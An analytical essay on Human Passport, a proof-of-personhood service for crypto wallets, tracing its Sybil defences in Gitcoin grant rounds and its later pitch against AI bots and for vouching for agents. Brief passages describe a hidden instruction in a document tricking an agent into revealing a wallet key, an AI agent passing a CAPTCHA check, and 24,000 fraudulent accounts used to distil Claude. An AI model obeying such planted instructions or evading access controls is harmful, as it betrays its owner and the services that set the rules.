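# Human Passport's claim to protect online systems from AI-driven bots and fake accounts

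## What Passport checks and what it is meant to stop

Human Passport is an online service that scores how likely a crypto wallet is to belong to a real, unique person. A crypto wallet is an address on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that its owner uses to send and receive digital money. Anyone can open many wallets without giving a name, so projects that hand out money, votes or access per person use Passport to decide which wallets to accept.

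Gitcoin, a platform that raises donations for open-source software and other public goods, built the service in 2022 as Gitcoin Passport. It was briefly called Passport XYZ, and the Holonym Foundation acquired it in December 2024. Holonym has sold it as Human Passport, under its human.tech brand, since February 2025. human.tech's *Human Passport* (2025) reports more than two million users and over 120 client projects. Holonym now presents the product largely as a way to tell people from AI bots, but Gitcoin built it to stop one person from posing as many, which is an older and narrower problem.

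### One donor posing as a hundred

In a Sybil attack, one person or group runs many accounts to take several shares of something that the organisers wanted to divide per person. Human Passport's *What Is Proof of Personhood?* traces the term to a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. Gitcoin was unusually exposed to such attacks because of its rule for dividing money.

That rule is quadratic funding. A sponsor puts up a pool of matching money, the public gives to the projects it likes, and the pool tops up those gifts in a way that rewards the number of donors more than the size of their donations. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, set a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts. Subtract the gifts themselves, and the remainder is what the sponsor has to add:

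raw match = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)² − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

A single gift of $100 earns no match, since (√100)² − 100 = 0. If the same $100 comes as $1 gifts from a hundred accounts, the square roots add up to 100 and the raw match is 100² − 100 = $9,900. When the accounts belong to a hundred different people, this is the intended result, because each of them alone would give too little to something that mostly benefits others, and the match makes up for it. But if one donor opened all hundred accounts, the sponsor pays $9,900 to match one person's gift, which should have earned nothing.

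Sponsors have limited pools, so they scale the raw match down. In the version that Buterin and colleagues propose for a fixed budget, the sponsor multiplies the match by a factor α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, the hundred accounts bring in $990. A donor still gains by adding accounts, because spreading a fixed sum G evenly over n accounts earns a match of α × G × (n − 1). With $100 to spread and α at 0.1, each extra account adds $10. When the pool is fixed, that money comes out of the other projects' shares.

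Buterin and colleagues distinguish this kind of fraud from collusion, in which several real people coordinate their gifts. Colluders have to trust each other. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) gives a small example from Gitcoin. If two project owners back each other's projects, each gains the full sum they put in, but an owner whose partner fails to reciprocate loses half of it. Members of larger cartels also have an incentive to cheat. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, a hundred people give $1,000 each and share the proceeds, and a member who secretly keeps her $1,000 ends up $801 better off than if she had paid. A Sybil attacker does not need to trust anyone, because one person controls all the accounts. Buterin and colleagues therefore regard fraud as the simpler but more devastating of the two problems, and identity verification as the most clearly necessary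 remedy.

Airdrops, free distributions of crypto tokens to users, attract the same attack, although they don't involve a square-root formula. Decentralised.co described the method in a 2023 explainer on Passport. An attacker works out which pattern of use is likely to qualify a wallet for the tokens, repeats it across hundreds of wallets, claims the tokens on the day of release and sells them.

### From wallet to score

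A Passport user connects a wallet to the app and collects Stamps. Each Stamp records one verified fact about the user, such as control of a GitHub account or phone number, possession of a government ID, or a long wallet history. Each Stamp has a weight, and the weights add up to the user's Unique Humanity Score. A project screening its users looks up the score through Passport's servers, or on a blockchain if the user has recorded it there, and admits wallets that reach its threshold, which is 20 by default.

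The weights vary a great deal. These are some of the maximum values in Human Passport's *Passport Stamp Weights*, following a revision in January 2026:

| Stamp | Weight |
|---|---|
| Transaction history on Ethereum and related networks | 22.541 |
| History with NFTs (unique digital tokens) | 22.053 |
| Government ID | 16.026 |
| Identity Staking (a deposit of tokens behind an identity) | 12.506 |
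| GitHub activity | 6.026 |
| Face check | 6.0 |
| Phone number | 1.521 |

A government ID alone does not reach the passing score of 20, but an ID and a face check together score 22.026. A phone number earns less than a tenth as many points as an ID. A very active wallet can pass without any document. Human Passport's *Credential Map and Weights* splits the Ethereum Stamp into graded steps, and only a wallet that clears the highest step scores above 20 on that Stamp alone.

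Smaller Stamps have conditions meant to make a new account useless. The Discord Stamp gives 2.8 points to a user whose account is more than a year old, belongs to at least ten servers, and has at least two verified connections to outside services. The Stamp for Steam, a gaming platform, also gives 2.8 points and requires at least 100 hours of play, with no more than half of that time in one game.

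Passport also tries to stop people from using one set of accounts to verify any number of wallets. According to Passport XYZ's *Scoring mechanisms*, the servers keep a hash of each Stamp, a kind of digital fingerprint, and count the Stamp only for the wallet where it first appeared. A second wallet with the same GitHub account gets no credit for it. Stamps also expire after 90 days, and users have to renew them.

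According to *Scoring thresholds*, Human Passport's data scientists chose the threshold of 20 by comparing the Stamps of known Sybils with those of known humans. A project that raises the threshold to 25 or 30 will stop more attackers but also turn away more honest people who cannot or will not collect enough Stamps. Projects can also change the Stamps' weights, drop some Stamps, or make others compulsory.

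Passport is designed to raise the cost of forgery, which is the amount an attacker must spend to get one fake identity accepted. Passport XYZ planned a version of the score in dollars, adding the value of any tokens the user had staked to an assumed price for obtaining each Stamp dishonestly. A project would then require a Passport that costs at least as much to fake as an attacker could gain from it. In the quadratic funding example, with the match scaled to a tenth, a donor with $100 to spread breaks even at $10 per extra account, and a donor with $10,000 breaks even at $1,000. A score of 20 can therefore be ample protection in one funding round and far too low in another where an attacker has more to gain.

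### Wallet histories and identity documents

Unlike Stamps, model-based detection, which Gitcoin itself later turned to, requires nothing from the user. Machine-learning models read a wallet's public transaction history and estimate whether a human or a Sybil controls it. A project submits the wallet's address and receives a score from 0 (probably a Sybil) to 100 (probably human), or −1 if the wallet has too little history to judge. The company trained the models on wallets it had already labelled as human or Sybil. The Ethereum model checks each history against more than 50 features, and Human Passport's *Available models and recommended scores* suggests a cutoff of 50.

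The company keeps those features secret. Human Passport's *Models API* acknowledges that each published change to the Stamps and their weights helps Sybils work out how to pass, while attackers cannot study a hidden model in the same way. It suggests using the model first, so that most users pass because of their wallet history without noticing the check. The rest, including newcomers to crypto with no history, can collect Stamps instead. The two methods overlap, because the large Ethereum and NFT Stamps in the table are themselves outputs of the models. An established wallet is therefore judged on the same kind of evidence either way.

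A project that already has a list of wallets, such as the claimants of an airdrop, can also send it to Passport's data team for checking before paying out. Human Passport's *Passport Data Services* gives a price of $0.05 per address, or $5,000 for a list of 100,000. The team runs the models over the list, then searches it for clusters, which are groups of wallets that were funded from the same source or behave alike. Clustering can expose a farm whose wallets look ordinary individually. Human analysts review the results before the client gets a report.

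Projects that want firmer evidence can use Human ID, another human.tech product. It checks government documents, phone numbers and faces, and passes on the result as a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to Human Passport's *Individual Verifications*, the user first completes the check with an outside verification company, for instance by scanning a passport. The user's device then stores a signed credential. When a project needs evidence, the device computes a proof that the wallet's holder has passed the check, and a blockchain records that the proof is valid. The project learns that the person passed, but not their name or document number. A proof can also show uniqueness, for example that the user has never claimed this airdrop from another address.

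The user's personal data is hidden from the project and the public ledger, but the verification company still sees the document. According to human.tech's *FAQs*, the company receives the data over an encrypted channel, and human.tech asks it to delete the data after a successful check. For document checks, the user also takes a selfie, which has to match the photograph. Each identity can verify one wallet, and the user receives a token that expires after a year and cannot be moved to another wallet. For phone checks, Human ID refuses burner phones and virtual numbers, which an attacker could collect cheaply.

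### Present, unique, independent

These tools supply what is usually called proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the same system. Human Passport describes it as an answer to two questions: whether the user is human and whether this is the user's only account. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, answers at best the first, since one person can open a thousand accounts by solving a CAPTCHA for each. The face check in Human ID addresses both questions, with a liveness test that looks for a real person and a uniqueness test that checks that the face has not already been verified. For a Stamp such as a GitHub account, Passport relies on removing duplicates, which stops the same account from counting for two wallets.

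That definition leaves out a third question, whether the human acts independently or for someone else. Marketing about "real humans" tends to leave out both this question and the difference between a bot and a Sybil.

A person can use a bot without gaining a second identity. *Clear Human Web* (2026), by the independent researcher Lorenzo Porcelli, describes a scheme in which websites admit only visitors whom a person vouches for. Each person uses a European digital identity document to get a limited number of anonymous tokens, and uses one token at each site. In Porcelli's example, a woman called Alice lets a program fetch pages for her. The program uses her tokens and gets no more access than she would have had herself. Similarly, if a donor verified one wallet and had an AI agent send one gift from it, a quadratic funding round would correctly count one donor.

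An AI agent can also mount a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities to inflate its own reputation. The problem there is the number of identities, and the paper proposes tying each one to a verified human or organisation so that others can see when several have the same owner.

The opposite case, a Sybil attack carried out entirely by people, took place on Idena, a blockchain that set out to give every person one account, one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines Idena's record from August 2019 to May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so the study is partly a founder's account. The puzzles kept bots from creating fake accounts in that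 period, and few people could manage more than one account at a time. But the rewards, as little as $2 to $14 for half an hour's work, were enough to create a trade in verified humans. Operators, called puppeteers in the study, had participants prove their uniqueness on schedule and hand over the secret keys to their accounts, at best for a payment. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts and almost half of the rewards.

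Each of those accounts could have a different real person behind it, and the network still failed to give one person one share. Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish *de jure* Sybil resistance, which keeps out bots and duplicates, from *de facto* resistance, which would also have to catch humans who act like bots on someone else's instructions. Frequent renewal did not help, since the puppeteers' recruits turned up for the next round of puzzles. Passport used to award points for Idena status but dropped that Stamp because users found it too hard to earn and the upkeep was too much work.

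Of Passport's tools, clustering comes closest to answering the third question, because a common source of money can link wallets no matter who holds them. A check on the person cannot do this. In Porcelli's scheme, Alice could sell her tokens to a stranger instead of giving them to her own program. A website could not tell which she had done, and could only limit how many tokens she had available to sell.

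## The Gitcoin years: protection against fake donors, with AI a side issue

Gitcoin had the sale of identities in mind from Passport's first year. In *Knowledge Transfer*, Kevin Owocki (2022), a co-founder who had just left Gitcoin's leadership, set out his understanding of the Sybil problem after two and a half years of watching the grants programme grow. His list of expected attackers ranged from "script kiddies" (amateurs using other people's tools) and petty criminals to organised crime and nation states, but did not include AI.

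He proposed scoring each identity in dollars, by its cost of forgery. In his example, a Twitter account costs $0.10 to fake. BrightID and Proof of Humanity are services in which people vouch for each other, and faking their verification costs $10 and $100 respectively. A user with all three scores $110.10. Across the whole system, the cost of forging identities plus the cost of bribing their owners has to exceed what an attacker could steal. Owocki warned that if an identity costs as much as the money at stake, only rich people can have one. He also expected attackers to adapt with every round, so Gitcoin would have to keep changing its defences.

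Gitcoin's 2023 sales deck, *Protect What Matters*, has the same emphasis and doesn't mention AI. It opens with the $656 million that the crypto industry lost in half a year to hackers, phishing and "rug pulls", in which a project's developers make off with investors' money. Those aren't Sybil attacks, but a few lines later Gitcoin calls Sybils the biggest threat to crypto communities and offers Passport as the remedy.

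AI comes up once in Gitcoin's *Passport Product Marketing Brief* (2023), last updated that August. Under the label "Future forward", Gitcoin noted that AI and zero-knowledge technology were opening up a market for identity management. It planned to win customers in Sybil defence first, because that problem was well defined, and to use the resulting reputation and user base to reposition Passport later. Gitcoin did not yet present AI as a threat that Passport could counter.

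Gitcoin's blog post *Anti-Bot Solutions for Crypto and Web3* (25 September 2023) came closer to the later pitch. It covers six kinds of defence, including CAPTCHAs, two-factor authentication, behavioural analysis and limits on how often a user can act. A single sentence then notes that such methods have limits against bots with "machine learning and AI capabilities". The next section recommends Passport, with Stamps weighted by their cost of forgery and by how well they indicate a unique human.

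Gitcoin did not explain why a bot that can get past a CAPTCHA would fail to collect Stamps. It would have had to show that Stamps remain hard or expensive to obtain when software is used to obtain them. That is plausible for a government ID or a deposit of tokens, but much less so for a social media account. One of the six methods in the post is a network of people vouching for each other. BrightID and Proof of Humanity also work this way, and Passport offered Stamps for both.

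### The fifteenth round

By then Gitcoin had tested Stamps against its own fraud detection. Its fifteenth grants round, GR15, ran for two weeks in September 2022. Gitcoin (2022) counted 39,750 donors, who gave $1.3 million. They could take part without a Passport, but Stamps earned them a "trust bonus", which could increase the matching money their gifts attracted to as much as 150% of the normal amount. Gitcoin also used algorithms to look for Sybils among the donors' accounts. It "squelched" the accounts it caught, cutting their influence on the matching to zero.

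Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* concluded that Passport alone was "not a strong diagnostic tool for Sybils". It reported that the number of squelched accounts did not fall steadily as the trust bonus rose, though it should have if Stamps worked as a defence on their own. The correlation between trust bonus and Sybil label was low, and 58% of the squelched users had a Passport.

The 58% means little without the share of all donors who had a Passport. Gitcoin's analysts counted 20,055 donors who used one in the round, and Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* gives a total of 39,758 donors, of whom 9,176 were squelched. About 50% of all donors therefore used a Passport, compared with 58% of squelched donors. On these figures, Gitcoin squelched roughly 27% of Passport users and 20% of everyone else. This assumes that both posts count Passports in the same way, which isn't certain. Gitcoin's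 recap of the round gives 33,515 Passports with at least one Stamp, though some of their owners may not have donated. If most of them did donate, and the 58% includes them, Gitcoin judged a smaller share of Passport holders than of other donors to be Sybils.

The Sybil labels also came from Gitcoin's own algorithms, which looked at signals such as how many accounts shared an internet address. Nobody had independently established which donors were fake. A low correlation could therefore mean Stamps failed to pick out Sybils, the algorithms labelled the wrong people, or both. Gitcoin had just replaced its detection model, and the share of donors it squelched had varied between 5% and 36% over five rounds.

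Two features of the round could have hidden some of Passport's value. Attackers had a reason to get a Passport because it increased their matching money, and any attackers deterred by the Stamps never appeared in the data. Gitcoin had also promised that nobody's trust bonus would fall during the round, so some users with unremarkable Stamps kept the maximum bonus.

The Stamps themselves gave a more direct reason for doubt. Almost every Passport had a verified Twitter account, but fewer than half of those accounts had posted more than ten tweets, and fewer than a third had over 100 followers. Fewer than one in ten GitHub accounts had five or more repositories. Gitcoin pointed out that basic accounts are sold in bulk on black markets, although honest users may not have known to collect as many Stamps as possible. A member of the fraud team replied on the forum that attackers had been willing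 to put in more effort than expected, and he considered the result useful for re-weighting the Stamps.

None of Gitcoin's other signals separated Sybils from honest donors on its own either. Gitcoin's analysts recommended combining Passport with algorithmic scoring, and Gitcoin later did roughly that.

### Why GG20 moved away from Stamps

In spring 2024, for a round called GG20, Gitcoin stopped asking donors for Stamps and had Passport's model score their wallet histories instead. Donors had complained that it was too hard to collect enough Stamps for full matching. Gitcoin combined the scoring with cluster matching, a variant of quadratic funding that gives less money to projects whose donors all have similar giving patterns. Joel Miller, who created cluster matching, and Umar Khan, Gitcoin's data lead, explained the change in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*.

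Miller and Khan first argued that no matching formula can stop Sybils by itself. Suppose a donor can never gain by splitting a gift between two wallets. Then merging two wallets into one can never reduce the match. The same must hold for merging two real donors, because a formula based only on donations gives the same match whether two gifts come from Alice and Bob or from two wallets belonging to Charlie. So the match never falls as donors are merged until only one remains. But quadratic funding adds nothing to a single donor's gift, so the match must have been zero at the start. Any formula that gives extra money to groups of donors will therefore also give it to some groups of fake donors.

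Cluster matching makes a fake crowd less profitable. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe the calculation. Ordinary quadratic funding adds up a contribution from every pair of donors, while cluster matching uses pairs of groups. At Gitcoin, the donors to each project form a group. Someone who gives to several projects belongs to several groups, with a weight in each that matches the share of their money it received. For each pair of groups g and h, the formula looks at gifts to the project from donors who belong to one group but not the other:

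raw match = sum over all pairs of √(weighted gifts from g but not h × weighted gifts from h but not g)

An attacker who spreads $100 over a hundred wallets earns a raw match of $9,900 under quadratic funding. Under the group-based formula, the raw match is zero if the wallets give to nothing else, because they all belong to one group. The attacker can get around this by sending another $1 from each wallet, with half the wallets giving to a second project and half to a third. Each half then contributes 50 × $1 × ½ = $25, and since the formula counts the pair in both orders, the raw match is 2 × √(25 × 25) = $50. The attacker's payout after scaling depends on how that $50 compares with other projects' raw matches.

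A hundred real people who gave only to that project would also earn it nothing. In *Leveling the Field* (2024), Gitcoin describes a project called Crypto Babes Club that received gifts of similar size from 207 wallets, which were all created at about the same time and gave to nothing else. Gitcoin argued that even if those donors weren't bots, they were out of step with the wider community. That may be a good reason to give a project less, but it has nothing to do with whether its donors are human. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the formula mainly to stop Sybils and that it reduces only some basic patterns of attack. One round manager they interviewed objected that it penalises people who independently agree on which projects deserve support.

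### The tests and the "20% higher efficacy"

Joel Miller and Umar Khan tested cluster matching on donations from an earlier round with just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they split the gifts of each of the ten largest donors among up to 100 invented wallets, without adding any money. Under cluster matching, even a thousand fake wallets gained a project at most 0.2 percentage points of funding. The test did not involve Passport. The fake wallets also behaved much like the donors they came from, and cluster matching discounts wallets that behave alike. Miller and Khan said that other attack strategies might do better.

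They tested Passport's model by recalculating GG19, the previous round, as if the model had replaced Stamps. They had "no answer sheet" showing which donors were real, so a member of the team scored each project's legitimacy from 1 to 5, which the post calls a "hand-wavey approximation". The model took slightly more money away from projects that scored 1 or 2 and gave more to those with high scores. This is mild evidence in the model's favour, but it depends on one insider's opinion and does not show whether the model classified individual donors correctly.

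The post also measures how much matching money each method moved, in DAI, a token worth about a dollar. Cluster matching alone moved 180,234 DAI, the model alone moved 82,356, and the two together moved 227,453. Stamps moved only 9,643 compared with having no Passport, although this figure leaves out the effect of any attackers they kept from donating. The model's changes correlated fairly well with those of cluster matching (0.66), but the changes from Stamps did not (−0.13).

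Miller and Khan called the step from 180,234 to 227,453 a 20% increase, but it is 26% (the difference is about 21% of the larger figure). Their 20% seems to be the basis of the estimate that Gitcoin gave donors in *Passport's Model Based Detection*, which credited the model and cluster matching together with "20% higher efficacy" in distributing GG20's matching funds. But the 20% in the strategy post is only what the model added to cluster matching, and it measures how much money moved between projects, so it would be the same if that money had moved from honest projects to fraudulent ones.

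None of these tests distinguished AI-run wallets from those run by a person or a simple script. According to the post, the model may have looked good partly because attackers had not yet had a chance to game it, while they had been practising on Stamps for many rounds.

In GG20, the model classified 42.39% of wallets as very likely to belong to Sybils, and Gitcoin excluded them from matching. These wallets had given 22.55% of the donated money. Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* acknowledges that the model sometimes mistakes newcomers and people with few Ethereum transactions for Sybils, but gives no error rate, so the number of real donors among the excluded wallets is unknown. Gitcoin published its matching code and said it had done no "black-box" squelching, although the model's features were secret.

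Before the round, one organiser worried on the forum that his community would not qualify because it had little history on Ethereum. His project later received a very low match. Khan replied that over 80% of its donors had passed the model, and that cluster matching was the more likely cause because the donors supported a narrow range of projects.

### GG23 and later rounds

Human Passport's *Gitcoin Grants 22 (Archived)* records that Gitcoin used the same pair of defences in GG22, in late 2024. Gitcoin used them again in GG23, in April 2025. Its *GG23 Sybil Resistance Strategy* told donors that they needed no Stamps and that gifts from wallets without any history would probably attract no matching money. It also repeated the "20% higher efficacy" estimate, changing only the name of the round.

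GG23 had 9,991 donors and $600,000 in matching funds. The results puzzled some project teams. One project had raised $80 from 41 contributors and received $5,298 in matching, while another had raised $250 from 79 and received $356. In the comments on Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), one team asked Gitcoin to publish how many of each project's donors the model had filtered out. Another commenter alleged that some project teams were sending money to addresses that had passed Passport's checks, and that the owners then donated it back. Gitcoin replied that it was investigating. If the allegation was right, the scheme may have used real people, whom a test of whether donors are human would not stop.

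Human Passport (2025), by then owned by Holonym, described itself as both a defender and a grantee in GG23. It received about $20,000 in matching funds, tied with four other projects for the most in its category. The company was competing for money in a round that used its own model to help decide whose donations counted.

Stamps returned in GG24, in October 2025. Only two of the round's six programmes used quadratic funding, and Giveth (2025), a donation platform, ran both. Donors qualified with a model score above 50 or a Stamp score above 15, lower than Passport's usual threshold of 20. This gave newcomers a way to qualify that they had lacked since GG20. Giveth again used cluster matching, and also searched by hand for Sybils who had passed the eligibility checks. Removing them made no practical difference after cluster matching, which suggests that the formula worked well but gives little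 evidence of how much Passport contributed. Human Passport was again a grantee, and 604 of the 1,028 donors in its programme supported it.

The two programmes had only about 1,300 donors between them, compared with almost 40,000 in GR15. Gitcoin says the programme for privacy projects used a private voting system designed to prevent bribery. *Early thinking on GG25*, a forum post about the next round, lists AI agents among the fields Gitcoin might fund but does not specify any Sybil defence.

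## 2025 and 2026: Holonym makes AI the main argument

Holonym announced on 10 February 2025 that it had bought Gitcoin Passport and was renaming it Human Passport. The deal had closed in December 2024, after Passport's managers failed to raise enough money to run it independently. In *From Gitcoin Passport to Human Passport* (2025), Kyle, a co-founder of Gitcoin who had become Passport's chief executive, recalled about a hundred fundraising conversations in 2024. By then there were 1.25 million Passports and revenue was just under $1 million, but people told him that Passport had no "technology moat", meaning no technology that competitors would struggle to copy. The deal combined Holonym's zero-knowledge identity checks with Passport's user base.

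AI had a small part in the publicity. Kyle mentioned it in one sentence, and Holonym promised in its announcement to keep out bots but did not mention AI. In *Digital Identity Startup Holonym Acquires Gitcoin Passport*, the CoinDesk journalist Nelson remarked that AI agents may well pretend to be people when there is money in it. Holonym's chief executive, Shady El Damaty, told Nelson that the company was positioning itself "as an alternative to Worldcoin".

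Worldcoin, which had renamed itself World a few months earlier, registers people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. Its leaders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Holonym claimed to be bigger. human.tech (2025) said Passport had up to 34.5 million credentials, "almost 3.5 times more" than Worldcoin. In a press release, Holonym Foundation (2025) promised over three times Worldcoin's "identity proofs" and the world's largest proof-of-humanity service.

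But those 34.5 million credentials belonged to 2.1 million users, about 16 each. Each credential is a Stamp, so someone who connects a Google account, a GitHub account and a phone number counts three times. Because Stamps expire, the total may also include renewals. World passed ten million verified users in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. Crowdfund Insider's *World Network Reports Over 22M People Onboard, Over 10.2M Verified Humans* gives an exact count of 10,247,382. Since 34.5 million is 3.45 times ten million, Holonym seems to have compared Passport's credentials with World's users. World had almost five times as many users as Passport.

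### Bots that look human

Six months later, human.tech's *Proof of Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) made AI the reason to use Passport. Its argument has five premises:

1. Services used to be able to assume that whoever typed, posted or signed up was human. AI-written replies, deepfakes and large networks of fake accounts have ended that.
2. Bots now account for more than half of internet activity, and much of what they do is malicious.
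3. The usual checks don't work. CAPTCHAs waste people's time and still let bots through. Identity checks shut out people without documents and create databases worth stealing, and fake verifications are cheap to buy and will soon be possible to generate.
4. A service only needs to know that a user is a real, unique person. It doesn't need to know which one.
5. Real people act with purpose and variety over time, in ways that are hard to fake. Bots and Sybils act in bursts and follow predictable patterns.

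The conclusion is that services should combine several kinds of evidence, including how a user behaves, and that Passport lets them do so.

The traffic figures come from Imperva, a security company that sells protection against bots, and human.tech misreported them. It wrote that automated traffic made up 51% of internet activity in 2024 and that 37% of bot activity was malicious. Imperva's *2025 Bad Bot Report* (2025) gives 37% as bad bots' share of all internet traffic, which means that about 73% of bot traffic (37/51) was malicious. The mistake weakened human.tech's own case, because its figures imply that malicious bots made up only 19% of all traffic. Imperva also wrote that bots had overtaken humans "for the first time in a decade", but human.tech wrote that it was the first time. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at over 53% for 2025.

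Even the correct figures are of little use in judging Passport, because they measure traffic. One program that copies web pages can send millions of requests without opening an account. Passport's customers need to know how many of their accounts are fake, which Imperva's totals don't show.

The fifth premise is harder to defend because it relies on bots acting in bursts, even though human.tech had warned earlier in the post of "sophisticated systems built to look human", with a farm of 30,000 phones as its example. The two claims can be reconciled, since a bot may pass for a person for a day but not for three years. Nobody can backdate a wallet's history, every transaction costs a fee, and clustering can still expose a farm. These are reasonable points, but they concern the cost of an attack and the links between wallets, while AI makes it cheaper to vary how each wallet behaves. An attacker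 who starts early can have software use several hundred wallets irregularly, each in its own way, for a year before an airdrop.

human.tech would have needed to show that wallets run by AI still behave differently from people's wallets, and it offered no such evidence. Its examples were an airdrop by Story Protocol with over 200,000 wallets to check, two reward schemes for testing new crypto services, Gitcoin's grants, and voting in Optimism's Citizens' House. All of these are the kind of job that Passport did before anyone at the company talked about AI.

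The remark about fake identity checks also applies to human.tech's own Human ID, since a government ID earns most of the points needed to pass. The company has since added a stronger check. Its *Holonym Foundation Quarterly Update* (2026) for the second quarter reports that, from June, users could prove their humanity with the chip in a biometric passport. The issuing state signs the data on the chip, so an AI-generated picture of a passport cannot pass this check. But all three ways of checking a government ID earn the same Stamp, so an attacker can pick the weakest.

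That September, human.tech's Daniel Brunsdon wrote about the failure of CAPTCHAs in a CoinDesk column, *Kill the Captcha* (2025). Researchers at ETH Zurich had built models that solved every image challenge in a widely used Google CAPTCHA, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had got past Cloudflare's "I am not a robot" check. Brunsdon argued that harder puzzles drive people away while AI keeps improving. He proposed replacing CAPTCHAs with proof of personhood, which he compared to showing a passport at a border.

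He was right about CAPTCHAs, but he didn't explain how the replacement would work or what would happen if the same AI systems attacked it. The comparison also leaves out the border officer, who checks the traveller's face against the photograph. A Passport score shows that somebody collected Stamps for the wallet, but not who is using the wallet now. A person can verify a wallet and hand it to a bot later the same day. A CAPTCHA is at least meant to test whoever is at the keyboard. Proof of personhood can't keep software out that way, but it can limit how many accounts one person's software gets.

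### From keeping bots out to vouching for agents

In 2026 human.tech turned this limitation into a product idea. The titles on its blog reflect the change. From 2022 to 2025, one title mentions AI and none mentions agents, while six titles between February and May 2026 are about agents.

human.tech's *Privacy Is Digital Well-Being in an Agentic World* (2026), from February, explains the worry. When an AI agent posts a review, votes or moves money, it acts with its owner's credentials, but nobody has tried the product, weighed up the candidates or decided on the payment. The company concluded that proof of humanity becomes "foundational". This doesn't follow. If a verified human owns the agent, the review is still of a product that nobody has tried.

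A month later, human.tech's *Proof of Personhood and Agent Wallets Explained* (2026) introduced a scheme called Know Your Agent. A service would check whether a human or a bot is behind an action and, if it is a bot, whether a human backs it. The owner proves personhood once, and the proof then covers every agent the owner authorises. The service can confirm cryptographically that a verified human backs the agent without learning who that is.

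The scheme's other component is a wallet called WaaP (Wallet as a Protocol). That March, human.tech released a version for agents. Normally, an agent needs a wallet's private key to make payments, and whoever has the key controls all the money. A hidden instruction in a document can trick an agent into giving the key away. With WaaP, the agent only requests payments, and the owner decides in advance what it may do. In an example from human.tech's *The Authorization Layer for AI Agents* (2026), an agent can spend up to $500 within two hours, using only approved programs on the blockchain. Software on separate secure hardware checks each request before signing it. If the agent asks for more than the limits allow, the owner gets a Telegram message and approves or refuses.

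These limits protect the owner from the agent. They would also work for an owner who had never proved personhood, and they don't help a forum that an agent is flooding with posts. The forum would need the inherited proof, which human.tech may not have released yet. Passport counts each Stamp for only one wallet, so an agent with its own wallet would start with none unless something linked it to its owner. In May 2026 human.tech wrote that Passport "is launching delegated personhood" to provide that link. *For AI Agents*, a page in human.tech's documentation, already describes the feature in the present tense, but human.tech's list of Passport products, updated on 12 August, includes nothing for agents.

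*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) had already proposed a framework in which people delegate limited powers to an agent and services can tell on whose behalf it acts. Other companies had similar plans. World launched its own "proof of unique human" for agents with the crypto exchange Coinbase, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. World was also working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on ways to verify that a person had approved an AI system's action, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). human.tech acknowledged that Visa, Mastercard and Stripe were already shipping products for payments by agents.

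If delegated personhood works as described, a valid proof will show that a verified human authorised the agent, but not how many other agents that person has. WaaP allows several agents on a single wallet, so someone with 500 agents could pass the test 500 times. To prevent this, a service also needs a nullifier, a code computed from a person's credential that lets the service recognise the same person again without identifying them. The service could then treat the 500 agents as one participant. human.tech already uses nullifiers to catch duplicate Stamps and could use them here too. In the March post, however, it promised only that a service could confirm a human behind the agent.

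A valid proof doesn't show that the agent behaves well either. human.tech promises that owners stay accountable and that services never learn who they are. A forum could use a nullifier to permanently ban the owner of a spamming agent, and that may be all it wants, but someone defrauded by an agent needs the owner's name. Another human.tech product, Proof of Clean Hands, might provide a way to get it. Its users encrypt their identity data and set conditions under which others can decrypt it. human.tech did not include this in its description of Know Your Agent.

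Vouching for agents also conflicts with judging wallets by their behaviour. An agent that trades day and night for its verified owner may well act in bursts and follow predictable patterns, which human.tech described in 2025 as signs of a bot. By human.tech's estimate, roughly a fifth of blockchain activity is already automated. The features of Passport's model are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it gives such wallets lower scores.

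### The 24,000 fake accounts

To show that the problem was urgent, human.tech cited a case that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, had made public three weeks earlier. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they wanted to use to train their own models. According to human.tech, this happens when nobody can verify that a different human is behind each account.

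The case involves many accounts under common control, but not AI agents posing as people. Anthropic sells companies access to Claude for use in their software, so automated requests are normal. It objected to who was sending the requests and what they wanted the answers for. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and the three companies got around this by using resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

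Passport could have stopped this only if Anthropic had required every account holder to prove that they were a real person with no other account. Anthropic could not have exempted business customers or people who use Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, because the resellers spread their traffic across both routes. Such a rule suits businesses badly, because a company is not a person, one employee may have good reasons to manage several accounts, and a hundred employees may share one.

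When Anthropic bans a reseller's account, a new one takes its place. A universal rule with a limit of one account per person would have helped by requiring another person for each replacement. But Moonshot collected its 3.4 million exchanges through only "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account. A company could find several hundred willing people among its staff and their friends, or pay strangers, as the puppeteers on Idena did. Anthropic would therefore also have had to cap each person's use of Claude. And proof of personhood alone would not have shown that a customer worked for a Chinese AI company, because the technology is designed to hide such details.

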